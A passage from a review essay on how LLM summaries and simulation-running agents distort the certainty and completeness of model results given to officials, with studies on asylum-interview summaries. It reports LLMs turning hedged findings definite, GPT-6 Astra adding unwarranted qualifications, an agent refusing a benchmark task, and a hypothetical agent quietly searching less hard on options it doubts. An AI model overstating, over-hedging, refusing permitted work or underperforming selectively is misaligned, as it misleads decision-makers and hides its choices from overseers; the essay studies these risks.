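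The summaries for clinicians mentioned only 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those they mentioned, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, 38% to 42% became definite statements, and only about 2% became more hedged. The versions for patients were worse. Telling the LLMs to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised the share that kept their original certainty to between 56% and 63% in the summaries for clinicians, but about a quarter still became definite.

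The LLMs' errors do not seem to come from misunderstanding the hedges. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. The exact rates are less reliable, because a program picked out the phrases, and reviewers who checked a sample judged only 82% of its selections correct. The figures also cover more than hedges, since over a third of the phrases were plain denials, such as "no pneumonia".

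Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a similar tendency in scientific writing. Five LLMs summarised, paraphrased or simplified 500 abstracts, and another LLM compared the certainty of matching claims. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. In full radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences, far less than Du and colleagues' results would suggest. One reason is that this rate covers every sentence, including many that contained no hedge. Belem and colleagues checked their method against human judgements for single sentences, but not yet for whole documents.

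Repeated rewriting can make claims sound still more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, though, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. Repeated rewriting could also occur in policy work, since LLMs could write more than one of the texts between a model run and a minister.

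Hedges are probably lost from modelling reports too, because these reports use the same hedging words. The phrase "cannot be excluded", from the IPCC sentence on higher temperatures that delegates deleted in 2014, would fit easily into a radiologist's report. The rates of loss are less likely to be the same, because the hedges in a modelling report also include statements of its assumptions, which neither study focused on.

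### Abstracts and full papers

An LLM that reads only a paper's abstract may miss caveats given in the discussion. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had gpt-oss-120b read thousands of articles from eight journals and score how strongly each one stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, including *Sustainability* and *Healthcare*, the discussion made the weakest claims. In the humanities and social science journals, the strength of the claims differed little between sections.

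Thelwall used one LLM and did not compare its scores with human ones, arguing that what matters is how an LLM reads the text. Thelwall gave the LLM each full article, so the study did not test what it would write from the abstract alone. Still, many modelling reports are structured similarly, with results in an executive summary and limitations in a later chapter. An official who uploads only the executive summary may get an overconfident briefing even if the LLM keeps every hedge in it. The social science result suggests this may be less of a problem for economic reports.

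*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after LLMs came into wide use, while assertive words hardly changed. The timing is consistent with LLM-assisted writing being the cause, but doesn't prove it.

### Whether larger LLMs do better

Larger LLMs are clearly better at interpreting and using probability words. GPT-5.4 far outscored the small LLMs on likelihood, and the larger models within a family usually did better at turning numbers into words and back. Preserving someone else's hedges is a separate skill. To test it, Belem and colleagues asked smaller and larger LLMs to rewrite scientific findings as news, and counted how often the certainty rose or fell.

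| LLM | Certainty rose | Certainty fell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

The larger Claude model changed the certainty of findings less often than the smaller one. GPT-5.4 changed it about as often as its smallest version, but mostly by weakening claims. Journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, although the journalists may have worked from more than the one sentence.

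### LLMs that add hedges

Newer GPT versions have gone further in that direction. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 LLMs paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 qualifications per 100 words with no basis in the paragraph, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also retracted 7.9% of the original claims. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro added almost no such qualifications.

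Many of the retractions were improvements. Two PhD students checked a set of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers. Of the 18 changes that both called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and only one was unnecessary. But of 60 added qualifications from three LLMs, both students judged 36 redundant and only 16 warranted.

The wording of the request strongly affected how much GPT-6 Astra hedged. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, it added no more hedges than the authors had. A request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention reviewers produced about 80% as many hedges as the request about peer review. In the earlier audit of science summaries, asking older LLMs to avoid inaccuracies made their claims broader, so a request for accuracy can have opposite effects on different LLMs.

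LLMs can also weaken a text by taking no position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an essay-writing experiment in which heavy use of LLMs led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question.

In a study by Liao and colleagues, four readers found paragraphs with extra hedges harder to read and judged their authors less certain. LLM reviewers preferred the hedged paragraphs and gave lower scores when the researchers removed only the qualifications. A ministry that used one LLM to check another's summaries could therefore reward needless caution.

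## Experiments with people who decide after reading AI text

To find out whether an overstated claim or a missing range changes decisions, researchers have to give people AI-written text and record their choices. So far, their experiments have mostly been about exam questions, consumer products and political opinions, and the readers have rarely been officials.

### Medical questions

Cheng and colleagues, who defined rhetorical misalignment, recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each answered about six multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. After each answer, they read an analysis that one of eight LLMs had written in advance, and could then change their answer.

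Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after participants read the AI text. Averaged over the eight LLMs, participants changed 27.58% of their answers. About 17% of all answers went from wrong to right and 2.81% from right to wrong, so the text helped about six times as often as it harmed. The other changes were from one wrong answer to another. The 2.81% understates the risk to people who started out right, because it is a share of all answers. Roughly one in 15 of the initially right answers became wrong, while about three in ten of the initially wrong answers became right.

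| LLM | LLM's own accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

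The two Tülu LLMs are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different further training. The more accurate LLMs clearly helped more. It is harder to rank the LLMs by harm, because with an average of 117 answers per LLM, a single harmful change moves an LLM's harm rate by almost a percentage point.

Readers did not always adopt the LLM's answer. Among those whose first answer was right, 10.3% switched to a wrong answer when the LLM was wrong, and 5.6% did so when it was right. Of those whose first answer was wrong, 17.4% switched to the right answer after reading an analysis that had reached a wrong one. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the analysis. Everyone read one before answering again, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading it from the effect of reconsidering the question.

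Cheng and colleagues link the harmful changes to the LLMs' wording, using explanations that participants wrote afterwards. One participant chose the right answer for a patient who had earwax but could hear well, then abandoned it because the LLM mentioned "undiagnosed hearing loss". The researchers read this as loss aversion. They classed 58.9% of the coded explanations as showing authority bias, meaning that participants deferred to the AI as an expert.

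These explanations don't isolate wording as the cause. Participants wrote them after learning the correct answer, so hindsight may have influenced them. It is also sensible for someone who is right 46% of the time to defer to an LLM that is right 87% of the time. The analyses differed in their facts and conclusions as well as their phrasing, and Cheng and colleagues held the facts constant only in their test with simulated readers. Their human experiment shows that AI text can lead people to change right answers to wrong ones, but it doesn't show that language alone has this effect.

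The task also differs from summarising a model's results, because the LLMs recommended an answer from their own knowledge. It is closer to an official asking a chatbot what to do.

### Decisions from a summary and from its source

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) measures how often LLM summaries change the tone of product reviews. The published version adds an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals, and that they would pay 4.5% more. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

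The 32-point effect on purchases comes from bad summaries rather than typical ones, because the researchers picked summaries that had turned a negative or neutral review positive. In the published audit, about 26% of summaries changed the tone of their source. If each of those had the full effect and the others had none, summaries would raise purchases by about 8 points on average. The true figure is probably much smaller, since many of the changes in the audit were from positive to neutral.

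For long documents, the closest evidence comes from LLM readers. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 300 quarterly filings and 300 earnings calls from large US companies. GPT-5.4 mini summarized each document in 4% to 5% of its original length. Two other LLMs then read the original or the summary and judged whether it supported a negative, neutral or positive view of the company. The summary changed the verdict for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. Rereading the same original changed it for only 7.0% and 5.7%, so most of the changes were not random.

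Lee and colleagues traced part of the effect to missing context. They split the filings into individual facts and labelled some as headline results and others as context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting news. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had changed the verdict restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of procedural or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%. Telling the LLM to keep the context that readers need to interpret each point reduced the rate of changed verdicts on filings from 31.5% to 21.2%.

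This is the best evidence so far that dropping true qualifications can change a decision, although LLMs made the decisions rather than people. The changed verdicts aren't necessarily worse, because nobody knows whether the LLMs judged the full filings correctly. Policy summaries may lose more, since a minister may get one page of a two-hundred-page report, while cutting it to 4% would leave eight.

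### One-sided summaries and biased advice

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of selective omission on human readers. In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared either above the results or in the middle of them. A control group of 396 saw no summary.

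The summaries contained only information already on the page, but they changed people's responses. The table shows the difference from the control group in points on six-point scales, where positive numbers mean a more favourable response.

| Outcome | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
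| Policy support | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

The harms-only summaries seemed to affect policy support more, but the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. Putting the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly for the harms-only version, but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. Moving an AI summary further down the page would therefore probably not protect readers much.

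Benefits-only summaries had a larger effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. That is a concern for ministers, who often decide about subjects that are new to them. But Xu and colleagues' participants typically spent less than five minutes on the whole study, and could not click on the results to read more. The experiment shows the effect of a one-sided summary, but it included no balanced or human-written summaries, so it does not show that an AI-written summary has more effect than a person's.

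A conversation may give an LLM more chances to influence a decision. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city mayor and divide money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then revised it. The researchers had instructed the LLM to be liberal, conservative or neutral without telling participants.

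Participants moved their budgets towards the LLM's politics, even when their own politics were the opposite. Republicans who talked to the liberal LLM cut public safety's share by an average of 6.6 percentage points and raised education's by 5.0. Democrats who talked to the conservative one cut education by 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Noticing the bias did not reduce its effect. People who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, but the researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, so it may not be the reason.

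These participants had to decide on a budget, which is closer to government work than answering an opinion survey. But the budget was hypothetical, and an LLM instructed to be partisan is an unusually biased adviser. Nearly half the participants asked for the LLM's opinion, so some of the shift came from open advice rather than from how it presented facts.

AI text can also make one scenario more vivid than the others. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under a possible policy future. In an experiment on satellite cybersecurity with 894 people, writing these stories moved policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading an expert's account of the same topic. In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people, the difference was 0.16. Some of the effect may come from the act of writing, since the participants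 supplied much of the emotion themselves. An official weighing several scenarios could be swayed by a vivid story about one of them, even though the story contains no information about how likely that scenario is.

### Telling readers that an AI wrote the text

One proposed remedy is to label AI-written text so that readers treat it with more caution. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. GPT-4o wrote messages supporting four little-discussed policies, including geoengineering and importing medicines. Each participant read one message, which was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

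Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but the interval of −2.89 to 0.80 includes zero. Nearly everyone believed the AI label, so disbelief doesn't explain its small effect. The exception was older people, who responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

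The 9.74-point shift overstates how persuasive the messages were, because Gallegos and colleagues compared the same people before and after reading, without a control group that read something unrelated. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, which used such control groups, reports shifts of about 2 to 4 points. The missing control group doesn't undermine the finding about labels, which compares randomly assigned groups.

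Disclosure rules, such as the labelling requirements in the EU's AI Act, therefore can't be expected to correct a slanted text. A label signals to an official that someone should check the text against its source, but it doesn't show which way the text leans or what is missing. A label that made people discount everything an LLM wrote could also do harm, because they would discount accurate warnings. These participants were members of the public reading advocacy in 2024, and the label described the AI as an expert. Officials might respond differently to a plainer label on a briefing.

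### The missing trial with officials

No published experiment seems to have given real officials an AI summary of a quantitative model's results and measured what they decided. The closest is *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, a registered trial in Sri Lanka's economic policymaking due to run until January 2028. It gives participants access to an AI platform built on a specialised LLM, meant to help them use past evaluations in new policy. The planned outcomes are attitudes to evidence, views of AI tools, use of the platform and one survey question about practice. These may show whether officials use more evidence, but not whether a summary's omissions changed a decision.

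Other work measures policymakers' preferences. *GenAI* studies Italian policymakers' preferences about using AI to produce evidence syntheses, and *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* describes a registered experiment on whether policymakers choose syntheses by experts, by AI or by AI with expert involvement. A policymaker who prefers expert involvement may still miss what an AI summary left out.

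The invented epidemic with three closure options could supply the material for a direct test. Researchers would write a technical report around the table, add that hospitals can cope with up to 20,000 deaths, and randomly assign officials to four groups:

| Group | What they read |
|---|---|
| Full report | The technical report, including the table |
| AI summary | An LLM's one-page summary of the report |
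| AI summary with ranges | The same summary with any missing ranges restored |
| Analyst's summary | A government analyst's one-page summary of the report |

Each official would choose between no measures, partial closures and full closure. If the LLM tends to give only the medians, more officials would probably choose no measures after reading its summary than after reading the full report. Adding the ranges back to the summary would test whether leaving them out caused the difference. The experiment needs the analyst's summary because officials without an AI summary would usually read another summary.

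The choice has no correct answer, so officials in the trial should also estimate how likely deaths are to exceed 20,000 without measures. The correct estimate comes from the model runs, and would be about one in five if the runs follow a smooth curve through the table's figures. An official who thinks the risk is close to zero has misunderstood the results, whichever option they choose.

The LLM should write a new summary for each official, because a trial with one summary would mostly measure the effects of that text's quirks. Researchers should also vary the figures in the table, as in an audit.

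Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share choosing no measures would take nearly 400 officials per group, or about 1,600 in all. Detecting a 20-point effect would take fewer than 100 per group. These numbers are feasible, as about 2,600 World Bank and UK aid staff answered the disease problem. Giving each official several cases would make better use of a small sample. In *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?*, Keeble (2026) plans to give each policymaker four cases in a survey that does not involve AI, using the first case for the main comparison and all four for further analysis.

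Afterwards, officials from different groups could discuss the decision and choose again. In a real meeting, one person who has read the full report might correct a bad summary, or might be outvoted by colleagues who have read only the summary.

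## AI systems that choose and run the simulations

When an AI agent picks which simulations to run, there are no results for the scenarios it skips, so a minister has nothing to compare the agent's report with. A log of the runs helps only partly, because it omits the scenarios the agent could have tried but didn't. An epidemic model with ten settings, each with three possible values, allows 59,049 different runs, and an agent may make a few dozen.

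Human modellers also have to choose which simulations to run, but the public inquiry could at least ask John Edmunds afterwards why SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdown. An AI agent that chooses the runs has the same power as the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion, who designs the investigation. It has this power even if nothing in its training or instructions pushes it towards one option. It also has an honest reason for not mentioning a scenario it never ran.

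### From a question to a recommendation

*LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about drug manufacturing using an industrial simulation of how a drug crystallises as it cools. Five of the system's six parts are GPT-4o with different instructions, and the sixth, the executor, is ordinary software.

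1. A requirement analyser turns the user's question into a task description and a list of requirements.
2. A planner, which has a list of the available simulation functions, writes an outline that marks where a simulation would help. Its instructions tell it not to fill in settings or predict results.
3. An operator works through the outline. At each simulation step, it writes Python code with exact settings.
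4. The executor runs the code and returns the results to the operator. If the code fails, the operator gets an error message and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
5. An interpreter, an LLM that can read images, describes the simulation's charts in words.
6. A reporter combines the other parts' texts into an answer for the user.

Each experiment changes one setting and keeps the others fixed:

```
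x  = (x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)
x′ = (x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, xₙ)
compare f(x) with f(x′)
```

Here x is the list of current settings, δ is the change and f is the simulation. Changing one setting at a time shows what caused a difference, but it can miss measures that work only in combination. An agent running an epidemic simulation that tested school closures and home working separately might report that neither stops the epidemic, although the two together would.

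In one task, the user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. GPT-4o without the simulation suggested cooling more slowly, at 3°C an hour instead of 5.25°C. The full system compared the two rates in the simulation and found that the faster one gave larger crystals, so it recommended going above 5.25°C. This was an improvement, since GPT-4o's suggestion would have made the crystals smaller according to the simulation. But the answer cites no run above 5.25°C to support its recommendation.

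The system also skipped many useful runs. Over five tasks, human reviewers judged 94% of its simulation runs appropriate, but it made only 64% of the runs they considered necessary. Xia and colleagues analysed 17 simulation results from this version. If the percentages refer to those, the system made 16 of the 25 necessary runs. Without the requirement analyser, there were 30 results to analyse, but the share of necessary runs it made rose only to 69%, and the share of its runs judged appropriate fell to 65%.

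Two senior specialists gave the full system 4.1 out of 5 for correctness, based on how well its results and reasoning fitted their own experience. This is a sensible way to catch nonsense, but a specialist might mark down a surprising result that the simulation supports. Xia and colleagues also counted a reduction in vague expressions as an improvement, from 57 per 1,000 words with GPT-4o alone to 14 with the full system. The expressions they classed as vague include "if", "would" and numerical ranges. An engineer may prefer a summary without these, but a summary of an epidemic model needs all three.

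### Three other prototypes

*Simulation Agent* (Kleiman, Frank and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general tool from the consultancy PwC. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) presents MechSim, which compares several simulators and explains why they give the results they do. In *EpiWorld*, an LLM proposes epidemic measures and tests them on a learned model of US states.

| System | Task | Main result | Check of the text against the numbers |
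|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues' system | Improve a crystallisation process | Made 64% of the necessary simulation calls | Two specialists compared it with their own knowledge |
| Simulation Agent | Answer business users' "what-if" questions | None measured | None reported |
| MechSim | Rank policies for Covid-19, measles and supply chains | On Covid-19, 82–83% of its top three policies were among the best, against 67–80% for the strongest rival method | An LLM checked the claims, and other LLMs scored the explanations |
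| EpiWorld | Choose measures against Covid-19 and influenza | Simulated hospitalisations 22–59% lower than under a reference policy | The main tests scored the policies, not the text |

Simulation Agent gives GPT-4o tools for changing a model's inputs, running it and reading the results. The raw output is too large for the LLM, so another program first reduces it to a summary of key indicators. By choosing those indicators, the developer determines which results reach the LLM.

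MechSim does the most to check its text. If its text includes the claim that closing schools lowers the peak of an epidemic by reducing infections between children, an LLM checks whether the simulator contains that mechanism, and the system can rerun the simulator with different assumptions to see whether the effect changes. IIASA's final energy reports left out reruns of this kind, so an agent can also give readers runs that a human team would have omitted.

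The check did not clearly make the explanations more faithful, though. LLM judges scored faithfulness from 1 to 5. On Covid-19, MechSim tied with the best rival method when it used one LLM and did worse with the other two. The researchers also supplied the six to nine policies that MechSim ranked, so the test can't show whether it would have missed any on its own.

EpiWorld's 59% reduction is a simulated result, based on real US data from the Omicron wave, that compares the LLM's measures with what states had done. In a separate test with artificial Covid-19 data, the researchers reran the policies in the simulator that had produced the data. The LLM's policy reduced hospitalisations by 25.5% there, compared with 22.0% in the learned model, and all six methods ranked in the same order in both. This is good evidence that the LLM was not just exploiting errors in the learned model. The 59%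 figure has no such check, because nobody can rerun the real Omicron wave.

Governments also care about more than hospitalisations. A simple rule that matched the LLM's overall strictness achieved 59% of the basic version's reduction, so better timing and targeting explain part of the gain. EpiWorld also uses public-health guidance to limit how strict the measures may be at each stage. Of 2,640 proposals, 41% fell outside these limits, mostly because the LLM kept masks and testing in place while a wave was declining. The researchers classed about 2% as unsafe and flagged them for human approval.

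*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) describes AI agents that build the epidemic model itself from a scenario written in plain language. A reader would then have to ask which equations the agents left out, as well as which simulation runs.

### What emergency planners noticed

Two studies at Carnegie Mellon University suggest that decision-makers benefit from seeing and choosing simulation runs themselves. Both studies involved the same university team of emergency planners. LLMs simulated the members of a crowd, so the studies do not test AI agents that choose the runs.

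For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked mainly with five planners over 16 months. The first prototype simulated how students would react online to a lockdown message. The planners doubted it because they could not compare it with real conversations. The team switched to simulating a stadium evacuation during a graduation ceremony, where they could watch a real crowd leave. When a simulation without an emergency matched what they had seen, one planner said it gave them "some baseline trust".

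That trust made the planners willing to consider a bomb threat or severe weather, although the way people leave a ceremony is weak evidence of how they behave when frightened. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no chance to observe a real emergency.

The planners often realised what was missing only when they saw a run look wrong. In early versions, everyone moved at the same speed, and one planner asked about disabled people who would need a ramp. Another pointed out that graduates would look for their families. Neither point had come up when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed.

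The planners also thought of new runs. The simulation showed that opening an exit in the northwest corner would cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the staff who guide people made little difference. A planner then suggested an exit behind the stage, which the team dropped after the researchers simulated it and found it less efficient. An agent that went straight from the question to a recommendation would have given the planner no chance to suggest this run. The team changed its staff guidance and its procedures for different emergencies, and sent the northwest exit for a feasibility review, but it is unknown whether these changes make anyone safer.

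*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) let five planners change a simulation while it was running and return to an earlier point to try something else. Each planner worked alone on an active-shooter scenario, and in total they created 14 simulations and made 259 changes. One compared overall results to a final score: "You can see that a team lost, but understanding why requires watching the plays." Another noticed that people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium to reach the only accessible exit, a problem the planning team had not raised in its earlier discussion exercises.

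The planners found faults in the simulation too. The crowd formed orderly groups during the shooting instead of scattering. One planner questioned the simulated people and learned that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. Another thought the simulated people's answers were too similar. Li and colleagues had no comparison group, so ordinary discussion or a simpler simulation might have revealed some of the same problems. Still, the planners found the simulation's faults by examining the runs, which someone who gets only an agent's final text can't do.

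### Whether it is safer to let the LLM only interpret

PolicyEngine's developers use the simulation model for the arithmetic and the LLM only to explain the results. Kleiman and colleagues argue for this division in general, because an LLM asked what a policy would do may invent an answer, while a simulation produces numbers that someone can verify. The LLM then serves as an interpreter, "not as the source of truth". Anyone with the simulation's output can find mistakes in the LLM's explanation, so this use carries comparatively little risk.

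Software can do much of the checking for invented numbers. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports from the projections of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines the work of many modelling groups. The system aims to include only figures that a fixed calculation on the data can reproduce. It also restricts comparisons. For example, it compares two scenarios only if they differ in exactly one respect.

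The system still has to choose which results to report. Datta and colleagues describe a moderately sized dataset with five scenarios, three outcomes, four population groups, 50 regions, 52 weeks and 23 points on each uncertainty range. That makes about 3.6 million numbers (they give the total as 1.6 million), of which a report can use perhaps a few dozen. For state-level findings, the system ranks results by how far they differ from what the overall totals would suggest. An LLM then picks the two or three most relevant to policy. A state with very high deaths would rank low if that number was exactly as high as expected. The report could therefore leave out the number a governor most needs, even if every number it includes is correct.

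The omitted numbers do exist in EpiNarrate's data. If an agent also chooses which simulations to run, even a perfect check of its text against the output can't reveal what it left out. In the invented epidemic with three closure options, an agent could run only "no measures" and "full closure" and truthfully report that full closure cuts deaths by two thirds. Every number would match the output, but the minister would never learn what partial closures could do.

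The simulation's output can also be wrong, and an accurate summary will repeat the error. EpiWorld's 95% ranges contained the actual number of hospitalisations only 73% of the time, so an LLM that copied them accurately would still make the forecast sound too certain. Taillandier and colleagues call it "physics washing" when a rigorous simulation lends credibility to an LLM component that nobody has properly validated. They are writing about LLMs that play simulated people, but readers could make the same mistake with an LLM that chose which simulations to run.

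The argument for separation is right about fabrication, but it doesn't show that the whole arrangement is low-risk. It is strongest when people choose the runs in advance and the LLM receives all the results, though the LLM can still omit or overstate findings, as it can with any report. An LLM that chooses the runs is doing more than interpreting results, even if it does no arithmetic.

### How capable and reliable such agents are

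The measured failures may not last. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and a current LLM would probably miss fewer runs. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well LLMs choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The LLM proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. Their main measure is:

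```
compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the LLM needed
```

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. It refused one of the eight tasks, so its result covers seven. The multiplier of the leading LLMs has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

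None of the tasks involved a climate, epidemic or economic model. Each had a single score and gave quick feedback, whereas a minister has to weigh deaths, costs and schooling, and may wait years to find out whether the advice was good. An agent's skill at reaching the best score quickly may also make its report less balanced, because an efficient agent drops unpromising options early, and a minister may need to know how those options perform if the best one is politically impossible.

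An agent's choices can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano play the mayor of a simulated city of a million people and set business restrictions every week. In the simpler of two simulated cities, adding a paragraph about how infections lead to more infections and how epidemics respond to restrictions cut the year's infections by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten agents without the paragraph raised infections by about a third, while doing both roughly halved them. The agents that read the paragraph imposed restrictions earlier and more strictly. The comparison leaves out the economic cost, so fewer infections don't prove that these agents decided better. A developer who adds such a paragraph as background may unintentionally steer the result.

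If an able agent tried less hard on some tasks than on others, that would be hard to spot, whereas Claude Opus 5.5's refusal in TasteVal was visible. Suppose an agent has doubts about lifting restrictions early and searches less carefully for a safe way to do it. It would report that it found none, but so would an honest agent that searched carefully when no safe way existed.

Researchers could test whether the way an option is described affects how often an agent simulates it. For example, they could keep an epidemic model's equations unchanged, call one option "school closures" in half the tests and "option B" in the other half, and compare how many times the agent simulates that option in each half.

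## How governments use AI summaries and which safeguards have been tested

One of the best-documented uses of AI summaries in government is condensing asylum interviews. This use involves no quantitative model, but the official is in a similar position to a minister, reading an LLM's summary of a long record before making a decision.

### Asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches official notes about the claimant's country and summarises what it finds. Both run on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tools suspended. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summariser since April 2026.

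The Home Office tested the summariser in 2024. Officials who had summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, according to *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Their decisions passed quality checks about as often as the comparison group's, and none of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced them. However, specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding on decision quality therefore applies to checked summaries, and most officials now get unchecked ones.

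Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22%. A second review failed 30 of 56 summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' view that these rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate for a first check was probably between 16% and 28%, so chance doesn't explain the gap, though different criteria might.

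In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In the later check, a summary failed if specialists found it unhelpful for getting to know the case or scored it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also scored whether it left out the most important facts, but *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that a summary could not fail on that score alone. The 22% failure rate may therefore miss some summaries with serious omissions. The 203 summaries are about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced.

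Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told parliament in April that officials must still read all the evidence (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved in the pilot came from time spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the full record. This slightly overstates the case, because knowing the outline from a summary may help someone read the whole transcript faster. However, the pilot's results can't show whether officials read faster or skipped parts.

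Outside scrutiny of the Home Office's AI asylum tools has been limited. According to EIN's summary, a legal opinion for Open Rights Group argues that the Home Office may have a heightened duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and effects before using them. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays WIRED's report that the borders inspector is considering an investigation. The Home Office told WIRED that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

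### Other policy documents

The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output, according to a freedom of information reply reported in November (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Without central records, a ministry that discovers a fault in an LLM will struggle to find the affected briefings.

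Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of the University of Cambridge, tested how much the method of reading matters. They looked for the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways, which Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, presents:

| Method | What it produced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The standard for depth | Hard to repeat for a large archive |
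| A statistical program grouped words that occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to check |
| An analyst worked with a custom version of GPT-4 | 713 labels with quotations, then 12 themes | It followed instructions inconsistently |
| A script sent each document to GPT | 473 labels with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, merged into 9 | Someone had to decide how to merge the themes |

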